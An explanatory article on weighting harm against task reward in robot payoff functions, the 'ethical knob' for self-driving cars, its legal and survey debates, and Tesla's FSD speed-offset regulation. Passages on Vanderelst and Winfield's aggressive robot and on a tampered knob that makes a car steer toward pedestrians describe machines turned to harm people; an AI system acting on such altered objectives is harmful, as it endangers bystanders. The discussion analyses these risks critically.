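# Weighting safety against task performance in a robot's payoff function: the "ethical knob" in machine ethics

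## What does it mean to weight safety against a robot's task?

Machine ethics is the part of AI ethics that deals with the conduct of machines themselves, rather than the people who use them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* distinguishes a demanding reading of the project, in which a machine would have to be a moral agent in something like the way a person is, from a thin reading, in which it is enough that the machine's behaviour has ethical impact. Machine ethics in the thin sense amounts to the ethics of design. A robot with a safety weight needs only the thin reading, because it does not have to understand why injuring people is bad. Its designer includes harm in the score that the robot maximises, so that harmful behaviour lowers the score.

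### The payoff function

That score is the payoff function. It applies to policies, which are rules that fix what the robot does in each situation, possibly with some chance mixed in (turn left seven times in ten, right otherwise). *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes the general scheme, in which the designer defines a measure that gives every policy one number, and the numbers rank the policies from worst to best. The measure has several names. In reinforcement learning, where a machine learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, researchers call the total for one run its return. Economists call the measure utility, and control engineers put a minus sign in front and call it cost. Knox and colleagues point out that even a perfect optimiser is only as good as the measure it optimises.

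Suppose the robot earns some task reward r at each step of a trip and causes some harm c. A designer who wants harm to count pays the robot r − wc at each step instead of r, where w is the safety weight. Add these amounts up over the trip, then average over everything that chance might do along the way, and the payoff of a policy comes out as

V − wC

Here V is the task value, the average task reward the policy earns when harm is left out. C is the expected harm, the average harm the policy causes, measured in a unit the designer chooses.

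A delivery robot might have two routes to the same door. The fast route cuts through a crowded square and has a task value of 10 and an expected harm of 4. The slow route follows an empty service road and has a task value of only 4, because the parcel arrives late, but its expected harm is 0.

| Route | Task value V | Expected harm C | Payoff at w = 1 | Payoff at w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
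| Slow | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

At w = 1 the robot takes the fast route, which has a payoff of 6 against 4 for the slow one, but at w = 2 it takes the slow route, because the fast route's payoff falls to 2 while the slow route's stays at 4. The robot's map, its learning algorithm and the danger in the square are the same in both cases.

Expected harm combines how likely a harm is with how bad it is. An expected harm of 4 could be a scuffed shoe on every trip, counted as 4, or a 1-in-100 chance of an injury counted as 400. V − wC subtracts the same amount for both. Anyone who thinks the rare injury is worse has to count it as more than 400, because changing w affects both penalties equally.

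The designer's choice of what goes into V and C therefore matters as much as w. In their review of reward functions for self-driving cars, Knox and colleagues list several ways to get this choice wrong. Leaving a kind of harm out of the sum is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Including both a collision penalty and the car's repair costs counts the damage to the car twice, and so penalises a collision more heavily than w suggests. The most common fault is to penalise behaviour that tends to go with harm instead of the harm itself. They were confident that 13 of the 19 publications they reviewed rewarded or penalised driving habits in this way. One penalised changing lanes, even though a car may need to change lanes to avoid a pedestrian who stumbles towards it.

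V is also hard to define. An obvious measure, the share of the route covered, gives a robot that always stops halfway the same score as one that completes half its trips and never starts the others. Knox and colleagues would rather have a taxi that cancels half the time than one that always drops them halfway, and most people waiting for a parcel would probably prefer the robot that completes half its trips.

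### An exchange rate needs its units

The safety weight w sets how much task reward one unit of harm cancels out. At w = 2, one unit of harm cancels two units of reward, so the number means little unless the units are stated. Suppose the designer of the delivery robot had counted harm in units a hundred times smaller. The fast route's expected harm would then be 400, and its payoff at w = 2 would be 10 − 800 = −790. The robot would now avoid the square by a large margin in payoff, even though the square is no more dangerous than before. To restore the old payoffs, the designer would have to cut w to 0.02.

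The same thing happens from the other side. Double every task reward and the payoff becomes

2V − wC = 2(V − (w/2)C)

Doubling the task rewards while keeping w fixed has the same effect on the robot's behavior as halving w, because multiplying all payoffs by two doesn't change their order. In the example, the two routes would now have task values of 20 and 8. At w = 2, the fast route scores 20 − 8 = 12 and the slow one scores 8, so the robot goes through the square again. A team can easily make this mistake in practice by rescaling its task rewards, say to speed up learning, which changes the effective safety weight even though w stays the same.

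It also means that an outsider can learn rather little from the sizes of the weights. *When Robots Say No* (2025), a benchmark for robots that may refuse risky instructions, uses a fixed template in which the safety weight is larger than the task weight, which is larger than any of the weights on social matters such as trust. This order does not by itself give safety priority over the task, or the task priority over trust, because in a weighted sum a large enough amount of a quantity with a small weight can outweigh the others.

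Pricing every outcome in money lets a designer add them up without separate weights, but the prices then act as the weights, because somebody still has to decide what a broken leg costs. Knox and colleagues suggest this approach for driving, where even the penalties for breaking the law come as fines, hours lost to police and courts, and perhaps time in jail, with no obvious conversion between them. The approach has strong advantages, mainly that other people can check a price in money.

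### Why engineers like a single number

This approach is attractive partly because learning algorithms already maximise a single number, so a designer can add a harm term to the sum and leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged. It also has a philosophical precedent in act utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best total consequences. Applying that theory involves much the same calculation, with goods and harms multiplied by their probabilities and added up.

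An engineer can also adjust a numerical weight and observe how the robot's behavior changes. *ContactRL* (2025) did this with a robot that works in physical contact with people, giving separate weights to reaching the target, safe contact force, jerk (sudden changes in acceleration) and proximity. With a weight of 1 on reaching and 0 on everything else, the robot exceeded the 50-newton force limit in 52% of its runs. Adding the force-safety term reduced that to 13%. The final version also included terms for jerk and proximity, and it exceeded the limit in only 0.2% of runs. Engineers can also change a weight during training. *When Robots Say No* starts its safety weight at 0.6 of the final value and raises it steadily over the first 30% of the training steps.

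This ease has a drawback. Knox and colleagues asked the researchers behind eight of the driving publications in their review how they had designed their reward functions. In all eight cases, the researchers had adjusted the weights or the terms by trial and error until the car learned to drive in a way that satisfied them. A weight chosen this way reflects what looked acceptable in one simulator with one algorithm, and it is hard to see it as anyone's considered judgement about how much harm should count.

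The weight on safety is easy to change, so it is also easy to set to a harmful value. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016) describes a robot that simulates the outcomes of its possible actions and scores each one by how far a person would end up from a wrong response button. Replacing the person's score with the robot's own makes the robot egoistic. Negating the person's score makes it aggressive, and it steers the person towards the wrong button. In the payoff V − wC, the equivalent change is to make w negative, which rewards the robot for doing harm.

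### Limits and filters

A designer who doesn't want to trade harm against task value can, for example, set a fixed limit instead. The robot then considers only policies whose expected harm is at most d, and chooses the one with the highest V. With d = 0, the delivery robot has to take the slow route, whether the fast one is worth 10 or 10,000. Raising d to 4 makes the fast route admissible, and the robot takes it because it has the higher V. In *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein give this design a very general form, in which the robot maximises V subject to a moral principle that every policy either passes or fails. The principle need not concern amounts of harm. In *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021) built versions from divine command theory, virtue ethics and prima facie duties,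 which bind unless a stronger duty overrides them.

Limits are standard in safe reinforcement learning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a chapter on them, aimed at uses such as drones where "safety is a design requirement rather than an optional penalty". The software often enforces a limit through a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, that it adjusts as it learns, so limits and weights are more closely related than they seem.

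A limit on expected harm still allows some dangerous deliveries, though. If d = 1 in the example, the robot may take the fast route on one delivery in four, because the average harm is then a quarter of 4, or 1, which is within the limit. People in the square during that delivery are in as much danger as before. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to the usual methods. For systems where a single failure is catastrophic, they want the probability of failure to be exactly zero on every run.

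Their tool is a filter, which leaves the payoff function unchanged and checks each action after the robot has chosen it but before the motors carry it out. The filter lets safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones with safe ones. Even if the delivery robot had a safety weight of zero and headed for the square every morning, the filter would always send it round by the service road. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) calls this a post-posed shield and also describes a preemptive one, which removes unsafe actions from the robot's options before it chooses.

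Such a filter has to account for what an action leads to later. Rolling onto an icy ramp injures nobody at first, but if the robot cannot brake on the ice and people are queuing at the bottom, the filter must stop it at the top. Oh and colleagues therefore work with the largest set of states from which the robot can avoid failure forever, and they count an action as safe only if it is certain to keep the robot inside that set. They prove that a robot that learns with the filter on can end up doing its task as well as the best policy that never fails, which many engineers had doubted. This holds if the filter blocks every action that would take the robot out of the set and no others.

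The theorem assumes that such a perfect filter exists and that training starts from safe states. Real filters rely on imperfect models and delayed sensor data. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, extended shields to handle delayed observations and tested them on simulated cars, but this does not guarantee safety on a public road. Someone must also define failure for the filter, so the ethical question returns as a choice about what counts as failure. Oh and colleagues remark that their problem is the limiting case in which the allowed harm is zero or the penalty for it is infinite. In the example, w would be infinite, and if the designer had listed scuffed shoes as failures, the robot would give up any amount of task value to avoid the slightest chance of scuffing one.

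Machine ethics has had its own filters for years. Roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", as *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes it, checks a plan before the machine executes it and blocks the plan if it breaks an ethical constraint. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a recent successor that enforces explicit social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules while the system is running.

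### Two weights that share a name

The original "ethical knob", which Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor proposed for self-driving cars in *The Ethical Knob* (2017), weights the passenger's life against the lives of other people. It does not involve the car's task, so it differs from w, although the name suggests a dial that makes a robot more or less ethical. Some researchers do use similar language for a weight like w. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), the "ethical weight" is the importance of moral obligations relative to the agent's own goals.

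Both numbers fit in one formula. Let x be the weight on harm to the passenger and 1 − x the weight on harm to everyone else. Expected harm then has two parts, and the payoff is

V − w[xC₁ + (1 − x)C₂]

where C₁ is the expected harm to the passenger and C₂ the expected harm to others. The safety weight w stands outside the bracket and sets the price of harm in terms of the task. The knob x stands inside and settles whose harm counts for how much.

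Suppose a car must either swerve, with an expected harm of 3 to its passenger, or brake in a straight line, with an expected harm of 4 to a pedestrian. The task value is the same either way. At x = 0.5, the bracket comes to 1.5 for swerving and 2 for braking, so the car swerves. At x = 0.6, it comes to 1.8 for swerving and 1.6 for braking, so the car brakes. Raising the safety weight w from 1 to 10 multiplies all four numbers by ten, so neither choice changes. At x = 1, harm to the pedestrian doesn't count, however large w is.

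## What is the "ethical knob", and who should set it?

Somebody has to choose the value of the weight x before a car can use it. The manufacturer could fix it at the factory, a government could prescribe one value for every car, or the passenger could pick it before setting off. Contissa and colleagues asked what would follow if passengers chose the value. Their paper is mostly about how the law would treat such a control.

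### From three modes to a dial

The simplest knob has three positions. In altruistic mode the car always sacrifices its passengers to save other people, and in egoistic mode it always does the reverse. In impartial mode it counts every life equally and minimises the number of deaths. The table shows what the car does in each mode when it can only stay on course or swerve, and somebody dies either way.

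| Staying on course kills | Swerving kills | Altruistic | Impartial | Egoistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian | The passenger | Swerves | Tie | Stays on course |
| Several pedestrians | The passenger | Swerves | Swerves | Stays on course |
| Several pedestrians | One passer-by | Swerves | Swerves | Swerves |

A preset default or a random choice would break the tie. In the bottom row the passenger is safe whatever happens, so the knob makes no difference and the car minimises deaths. Users could change the mode from trip to trip, for instance when they have a child on board.

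These modes assume that the car can tell who will die. Contissa and colleagues accept the objection that real crashes are rarely so clear, and for uncertain cases they replace the three positions with a dial. The dial directly sets x, the weight of the passenger's life, and a third party's life gets 1 − x. For each manoeuvre, the car multiplies the weight of the person at risk by that person's probability of dying, then chooses the manoeuvre with the lower result.

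In their example the passenger sets x = 0.6. Swerving would kill the passenger with probability 0.5, and going straight would kill a third party with probability 0.9. The scores are

swerve: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30

go straight: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

so the car swerves. If the risk to the third party falls to 0.7, going straight scores only 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, and the car goes straight. An impartial car would swerve in both cases, because 0.5 is less than either 0.9 or 0.7.

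The passenger's life counts x/(1 − x) times as much as anyone else's, which at x = 0.6 is 1.5 times. The car puts its passenger at risk only when the danger to the third party is more than 1.5 times the danger to the passenger, which in the example means above 0.75. The setting changes the car's choice only when the danger to the third party is between 0.5 and 0.75. In that range the car goes straight where an impartial car would swerve, so more people die on average.

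When several people are at risk, the car also multiplies the weight on their lives by the number of people. If the deaths are certain, a car set to 0.6 would sacrifice one pedestrian to save its passenger (0.6 against 0.4), but not two (0.6 against 0.8). A setting of 0.6 therefore differs from the egoistic mode in the table, which would save the passenger at the expense of any number of pedestrians.

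High settings get much closer to it, with a ratio of 19 at x = 0.95. Contissa and colleagues consider a crash in which going straight is certain to kill a pedestrian, while swerving has a 10% chance of killing the passenger. Going straight scores 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, which is lower than the 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 for swerving, so the car runs the pedestrian over. They doubt that this would be legal. In another case, the passenger values their own life 99 times as highly as a stranger's, and the car still goes straight even though swerving has only a 2% chance of killing the passenger.

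Somebody also has to decide how to combine risks to different people, which the dial leaves out. Suppose going straight would kill one pedestrian with probability 0.9, and swerving would kill each of three passers-by with probability 0.6. Adding up the risks gives 0.9 expected deaths for going straight and 1.8 for swerving, so a utilitarian car goes straight. The philosopher Derek Leben has proposed an algorithm, modelled on John Rawls's difference principle, that compares manoeuvres only by the risk to the worst-off person in each. That risk is 0.9 if the car goes straight and 0.6 if it swerves, so Leben's car swerves.

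Contissa and colleagues find this result counterintuitive. Someone who did not know which of the four people they would be would face a 0.9/4 = 22.5% chance of dying if the car went straight, and 1.8/4 = 45% if it swerved. They think Leben's rule is more plausible for injuries that differ in severity. A car might reasonably cause three people to lose the use of one leg each to save a fourth from losing the use of both, though they call even that very debatable. In any case, a passenger could not use the knob to choose between the two rules.

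### What the law would make of it

The legal case for the knob starts from the wide latitude given to human drivers. According to Contissa and colleagues, a driver who did nothing to create the danger can justify staying on course in every row of the table above. If swerving would kill a passer-by, the driver can appeal to the difference between killing someone and letting people die. If the driver's own life is at stake, the driver can plead necessity. The defence varies between countries, but it generally covers people who do harm to escape a present danger of serious injury, provided that they did not cause the danger, could not otherwise avoid it, and acted in proportion to it.

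A programmer has a much weaker defence. Programming a car to stay on course is a deliberate decision, so the programmer can hardly claim to have merely let events happen. The programmer is also not in danger, and lawyers disagree about whether the necessity defence covers a person who harms one stranger to save another. Contissa and colleagues conclude that no jurisdiction would accept a car programmed to kill several pedestrians to save one passenger, even though a driver who made the same choice might go unpunished. Filippo Santoni de Sio, a philosopher of technology, objects to programming cars to minimise deaths, because the law does not generally let anyone kill an innocent person to save others.

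The knob returns the decision to the passenger, whose own life is at stake, so they may be able to plead necessity as a driver would. They cannot also plead that they merely let the car continue on its course, because they chose the setting in advance. The knob therefore has no effect in the bottom row of the table, where the car has to swerve and kill one person rather than several.

Choosing in advance deprives the passenger of one excuse, and it is not obvious why the other, necessity, should still apply. Necessity requires a present danger, and someone who sets the knob to egoistic while parked at home is not in danger. Contissa and colleagues answer that the passenger's life is at stake when the crash comes, and that the passenger foresaw this when choosing the setting. That seems reasonable for a passenger who would otherwise certainly die. It is much less convincing for the passenger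 with a 2% risk, and Contissa and colleagues question whether the defence would cover that case. They leave it to legislators and courts to decide how selfish a setting may be.

A passenger who escaped punishment could still owe compensation to the victim's family. An egoistic setting makes this more likely, so Contissa and colleagues expect insurers to charge more for it or cover less. A higher premium would discourage selfish settings without banning them. However, rich people could more easily afford these settings, which is awkward because the knob determines who gets run over.

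The knob appeals to manufacturers because it would shift most of the liability to the user. But a manufacturer is still liable if its knob allows illegal settings. For example, if the law forbids x = 0.95 and the knob goes up to 0.95, the manufacturer is liable along with the passenger who chose that setting.

### Letting the car turn the knob

Few passengers would know what x = 0.6 means, or whether they prefer it to 0.7. *A genetic approach to the ethical knob* (Iacca, Lagioia and colleagues, 2020) proposed that the car should learn the setting instead. Lagioia and Sartor worked on both this paper and the original proposal.

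In the design by Iacca and colleagues, neural networks set the knob, and a genetic algorithm improves the networks. The algorithm scores a population of candidate networks, keeps the better ones, makes altered copies of them, and repeats the process over many generations. The networks learn from collisions, and the aim is a trade-off between the passengers' ethical preferences and society's values. The researchers tested the method in simulation.

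The genetic algorithm can find a good setting only after somebody has defined a score for judging settings. If the score includes both passengers' preferences and social values, somebody must decide how to weight them against each other. The design therefore replaces the question of who sets x with the question of who sets those weights. A simulator can also generate as many fatal collisions as the algorithm needs, whereas real ones are too rare for a single car to learn much from its own.

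Letting a network set the knob also removes much of what made the original knob attractive to lawyers. The passenger's plea of necessity depended on the passenger having made the choice. If a network picks 0.7 and a pedestrian dies, the passenger and the programmer can both say they never chose that value.

### The case for leaving it to the user

Jason Millar, a philosopher and engineer, gave the best-known defence of user choice in *Technology as Moral Proxy* (2015). He argues that some devices make moral decisions on behalf of their users, and that a designer who builds in the answer takes a decision that belongs to the user. He compares this to a doctor overriding a competent patient, which is paternalistic even if the doctor's choice is a good one. According to Contissa and colleagues, Millar concludes that designers should try to build in options and leave the choice to the user.

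The comparison with medicine works well only when x is set below 0.5. A passenger who chooses such a setting accepts extra danger to protect strangers, much as a patient may accept a risky operation, and it would indeed be paternalistic to forbid it. Setting x above 0.5 moves danger onto people who have not agreed to it, and no doctor lets one patient choose another's treatment. Taken strictly, the argument from autonomy supports a knob that turns only towards altruism. Even then, it doesn't clearly justify the extra danger to a child in the back seat, who did not choose the setting either.

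Contissa and colleagues have a more practical reason for wanting a knob. If manufacturers fix the setting, they will compete for customers by favouring passengers over pedestrians, because passengers are the ones buying the cars. If the government makes every car impartial, many people may refuse to use self-driving cars, and everyone loses whatever safety the cars would have brought. A knob might persuade some of those people to use them.

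### Lin's objection and the problem of adjustable values

Patrick Lin, a philosopher who works on the ethics of technology, argued against adjustable settings in a 2014 *Wired* article whose headline called them a terrible idea. He worries that a company that lets customers favour passengers over pedestrians could also let them favour the young over the old, or the rich over the poor, and he argues that giving customers the final say would not excuse the company for offering such options. He also points out that choosing a setting such as "protect me" in advance looks like premeditation, whereas swerving in panic does not.

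Contissa and colleagues accept Lin's view of the manufacturer's liability and base their exception for illegal settings on it. A knob with a single dial avoids the worst of the menus Lin describes, because its setting applies to all third parties alike. His point about premeditation is a stronger objection to the knob, because it bears directly on the plea of necessity.

Lin worries about the settings that a manufacturer chooses to offer. Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield showed in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* that others are easy to add. Their helpful, egoistic and aggressive robots differed only in the line of code that scored the outcomes. They argue that this is unavoidable, because a robot that can predict what will hurt a person can use the same predictions to hurt that person on purpose. They conclude that engineering cannot prevent such misuse and that laws will be needed.

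The same change is easy to make in the knob's formula. The dial runs from 0 to 1, but if someone changes the software so that x can reach 1.2, the third party's weight becomes 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. The car's payoff then goes up when a pedestrian dies, and the car will steer towards pedestrians whenever that would do the passenger little harm. A real car would therefore have to enforce the dial's limits somewhere that neither the owner nor an intruder can reach. A weight fixed at the factory could be altered too, since it is also a number in a file, but a knob adds an official way to change that number, which the designer has to secure.

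### What people say they want

In *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan reported a series of online surveys from 2015. In one, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of lives saved.

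But people were reluctant to buy such a car. On a scale from 0 to 100, the median likelihood of buying was 50 for a car that protects its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice the buyer and a member of the buyer's family for the greater good. Regulation didn't help, as the median was 21 for a car that the government required to minimise deaths and 59 for one free of government rules on the matter.

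Most participants wanted other people to have impartial cars. This supports Contissa and colleagues' worry that a mandatory impartial setting would keep people out of self-driving cars, but not strongly. In 2015 hardly anyone had ridden in a driverless car, and the questions described a vivid death to people who were thinking about a purchase. Real buyers would presumably also think about price, comfort and the overall chance of a crash. The surveys are better evidence of how people would set an ethical knob if they had one, which seems to be in their own favour.

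### The case for one mandatory setting

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller start from the same preference but reach the opposite conclusion from Contissa and colleagues. In *Autonomous Cars* (2016), they argue that personal settings would create a prisoner's dilemma. Each passenger gains by turning the knob towards egoism, whatever the others do, but if everyone does so, they all end up worse off than if nobody had. This is because everyone is sometimes a pedestrian and then faces other people's egoistic cars. A single mandatory setting that minimises total risk would be safer for everyone, so Gogoll and Müller argue that accepting it is in people's own interest, even though their car might one day sacrifice them.

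The argument is easiest to see with unavoidable deaths, but it is also worth checking against the decisions about small risks that make up most driving, such as how much room to leave when overtaking a cyclist. Moving further out protects the cyclist but brings the passenger closer to oncoming traffic.

Let s be how far out the car moves, from 0 (right beside the cyclist) to 1 (fully into the oncoming lane). Suppose that in 100 million overtakings, 100s² passengers and 100(1 − s)² cyclists would die. The numbers are invented, but the shape is reasonable, since each extra bit of movement in one direction is more dangerous than the last. The car minimises

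xs² + (1 − x)(1 − s)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives s = 1 − x, so a car with a higher x leaves the cyclist less room. The resulting deaths are as follows.

| Setting x | Passengers killed | Cyclists killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 16 | 36 | 52 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 64 | 68 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

For someone who travels by car and by bicycle equally often, we can add the risk from one overtaking in the car to the risk from one on the bicycle. If everyone sets the knob to 0.5, the total is 25 + 25 = 50 per 100 million. If this person alone switches to 1.0, it falls to 0 + 25 = 25. If everyone switches, it rises to 0 + 100 = 100. Anyone who stays at 0.5 after the others have switched faces 25 + 100 = 125. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Gogoll and Müller describe, although the risk in any single overtaking is less than two in a million. Dividing all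 four totals by a thousand would leave their order the same, so the dilemma would remain even if the risks were that much smaller. Because cars overtake cyclists constantly, these small risks may well add up to more deaths than the dramatic crashes.

It does much worse when the settings are close together. Moving everyone from 0.5 to 0.6 kills nine fewer passengers and eleven more cyclists per 100 million overtakings, a net increase of only two deaths, or 4%. In this model, total deaths at setting x are 50 + 200(x − 0.5)², so halving the distance from 0.5 cuts the extra deaths to a quarter, while the number of deaths that shift from passengers to cyclists falls only by about half. Near the impartial setting, then, almost the only effect of a selfish choice is to move risk from passengers to cyclists.

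This is a problem for the claim that the mandatory setting is in everybody's interest. Someone who makes m car trips for each bicycle trip is safer with everyone at 0.6 than with everyone at 0.5 if 9m is more than 11, that is, if m is more than about 1.2, as it is for many people. Anyone who makes more than three car trips for each bicycle trip would be safer even if all cars were completely egoistic than if all were impartial. These people have no selfish reason to accept the mandatory setting.

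A government can still defend the setting by arguing that cyclists shouldn't have to bear risks for the benefit of people in cars. That seems to me the better argument, but it rests on fairness rather than on the self-interest of the people who would have to obey.

One compromise could be to cap the dial at 0.6, which in the model keeps the extra deaths to 4% and still leaves users some choice. Without the cap, selfish users would go past 0.6, because each of them is safest at 1.0 whatever the others do. The calculation can't show whether keeping some choice justifies the deaths of eleven cyclists.

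### Tesla's speed settings

Some Tesla cars already have a setting similar to the ethical knob. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, now called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. Its Speed Offset function lets the driver choose how far the car may exceed the speed limit.

The offset trades time against danger, so it is closer to the safety weight w than to the knob x. But much of the danger falls on people outside the car, who have no say in it, so the dispute about who should choose the offset is much the same as for the knob.

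Tesla has changed how much choice it gives drivers. A writer at Electrek complains that version 14 of the software, released in October 2025, removed the speed offset that drivers could set themselves. Tesla replaced it with five profiles called Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. Sloth stays under the speed limit, and Mad Max can go far over it. The European version kept the offset. Waymo also decided on its own to make its robotaxis more assertive.

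These are settings for driving style, and Tesla has not published any payoff weights behind them. The offset is an upper limit on speed that the driver can adjust. According to Tesla's *Article 39*, a page about its application for European approval, the core of the system is a neural network that learns to imitate good human driving. Such a network need not contain an explicit weight for injuries. A driver who chooses Mad Max is probably accepting more risk to other people, but nobody outside the company can say how much more, either in total or per minute saved.

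The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, was the first in the European Union to approve the system, in April 2026. At that point the offset went up to 50% above the detected speed limit. In a 50 km/h zone this allows 75 km/h, at which a car carries 2.25 times as much energy into a collision as it would at 50 km/h. InsideEVs reported that the Swedish Transport Administration recommended that the EU vote against the system unless Tesla removed the function. Drivers can also set ordinary cruise control too fast, but the regulators were bothered that the car would be speeding while it was driving itself.

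The offset also depends on the car reading the limit correctly. *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that a Belgian road-safety group found the system often misread speed limits and tried to overtake cyclists on streets where this is illegal. If a car reads a 30 km/h limit as 50 km/h, a 50% offset permits 75 km/h, two and a half times the real limit. An earlier Claims Journal report (2026) noted that Tesla's manual tells drivers not to rely solely on the system for speed limits.

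On September 29, 2026, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a non-profit organisation in Brussels, asked the European Commission and the member states to reject two speed functions of Tesla's FSD system, Speed Offset and Contextual Max Speed. ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) states the legal complaint in its title. Tesla needed exemptions from United Nations vehicle rules for several features of the system, but it had not asked for one that would let the car exceed speed limits in this way, according to Týden.cz's *Spor o Tesla FSD v Evropě sílí* (2026). Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told critics of the system in general that delaying its approval would cost lives. That is a serious argument for approving the system if it really is safer than human drivers, but it hardly justifies letting the car drive at 75 in a 50 zone.

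A week later, Germany's transport ministry took a middle position, backing EU-wide approval with the offset capped at 10% and arguing that small excesses can sometimes help traffic flow, as Nedelea reports in *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*. In November, RDW approved Tesla's request to cut the maximum from 50% to 10%, according to Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. The offset now returns to zero every time the car starts. Other speed functions are off by default, as IT之家's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026) adds.

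This compromise works roughly like a dial that stops at 0.6. Drivers can choose within limits set by regulators, but anyone who wants to speed has to select that option again on each trip. The reset probably matters more than it seems to, because many people never change a default setting. In the 50 km/h zone, the car may now go 55 km/h, which gives it 1.21 times the kinetic energy it would have at the limit.

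By early December, twelve EU countries, not including Germany, had recognised the Dutch approval of the system, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*. The Commission is preparing a draft decision, but says that everyone involved still wants technical changes before the system can go on sale across Europe. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) gives December 15 as a possible date for a vote on the draft. Approval needs the support of at least 15 member states with at least 65% of the EU's population. If the draft fails, the national approvals lapse after six months.

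Approving this one company's product would also oblige the Commission to start adapting the general rules for assisted driving, ETSC pointed out in an April letter, *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*. ETSC objected that the committee of national officials who vote on the approval meets behind closed doors and gives outside groups no formal opportunity to ask questions or state a position. Philosophers have mostly argued about whether the passenger, the manufacturer or the government should set the knob. In Europe, this committee currently makes the government's part of that decision.

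## How does behaviour change as the safety weight rises?

If a robot maximises V − wC, raising the safety weight w can never increase its expected harm, but it may leave that harm unchanged. A regulator could make manufacturers double w and see no reduction, and then a slightly higher weight might remove all of the harm at once.

### Why expected harm cannot rise

Suppose the safety weight rises from w₁ to w₂. The best policy at w₁ has task value V₁ and expected harm C₁, and the best policy at w₂ has task value V₂ and expected harm C₂. If several policies tie for best, any of them will do.

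At the low weight, the low-weight policy has a payoff at least as high as the other one:

V₁ − w₁C₁ ≥ V₂ − w₁C₂

At the high weight, the high-weight policy does at least as well:

V₂ − w₂C₂ ≥ V₁ − w₂C₁

Now add the two lines. V₁ and V₂ appear on both sides and cancel, so only the harm terms remain:

−w₁C₁ − w₂C₂ ≥ −w₁C₂ − w₂C₁

Collecting the terms in C₁ on the left and those in C₂ on the right gives

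(w₂ − w₁)C₁ ≥ (w₂ − w₁)C₂

Since w₂ is larger than w₁, the bracket is positive and we can divide by it. This leaves C₁ ≥ C₂, so the robot causes no more expected harm at the high weight than at the low one.

Raising the safety weight does not lead the robot to choose a more harmful policy. If the policy chosen at the high weight caused more harm than the one chosen at the low weight, it would need enough extra task value to outweigh that harm at the high weight. But then it would also have been the better policy at the low weight, where the same harm counts for less.

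Task value cannot rise either. Rearranging the first inequality gives

V₁ − V₂ ≥ w₁(C₁ − C₂)

The right-hand side is a nonnegative weight multiplied by a nonnegative difference, so V₁ ≥ V₂. The safer policy was already available at the low weight, but the robot chose the other policy because it earned more. When the delivery robot's safety weight rose from 1 to 2, its expected harm fell from 4 to 0 and its task value fell from 10 to 4.

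In *Penalty Methods*, their notes on an optimisation lecture, Venkatraman and Lakshmanan (2013) give the same argument for a cost that the optimiser minimises. The proof assumes nothing about how V and C depend on the robot's actions, so they need not be smooth or even come from a formula. *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* presents this generality as a major advantage of its method, which works for any real-valued functions on any set.

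The result is about total expected harm, though, and the harm to a particular person can still rise. Suppose the fast route spreads an expected harm of 4 over everyone in the square, and the only alternative is an alley where an expected harm of 3 falls on one stallholder. With a high enough safety weight, the robot takes the alley. Total expected harm falls from 4 to 3, but the stallholder, who was in no danger before, now bears all of it.

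### The response can come in jumps

Suppose the delivery robot has a third route, through an arcade at the edge of the square, with a task value of 5 and an expected harm of 2.

| Route | Task value V | Expected harm C | Payoff at w = 0.5 | Payoff at w = 1.5 | Payoff at w = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Middle | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Slow | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The robot takes the fast route when w is below 1.5 and the slow route when it is above 1.5. At exactly 1.5 the two tie. The robot never takes the middle route, because no weight gives that route a higher payoff than both of the others. The middle route beats the slow one only if 5 − 2w > 4, which means w is below 0.5, and it beats the fast one only if 5 − 2w > 10 − 4w, which means w is above 2.5.

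Expected harm therefore stays at 4 until the weight reaches 1.5, and then drops to 0. Engineers who tried weights of 0.5, 1 and 1.4 would see the same behaviour each time and might conclude that the weight does nothing. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a paper on the rewards used to train language models, proves the general result that when two actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in the rewards can make the optimal policy jump from one to the other.

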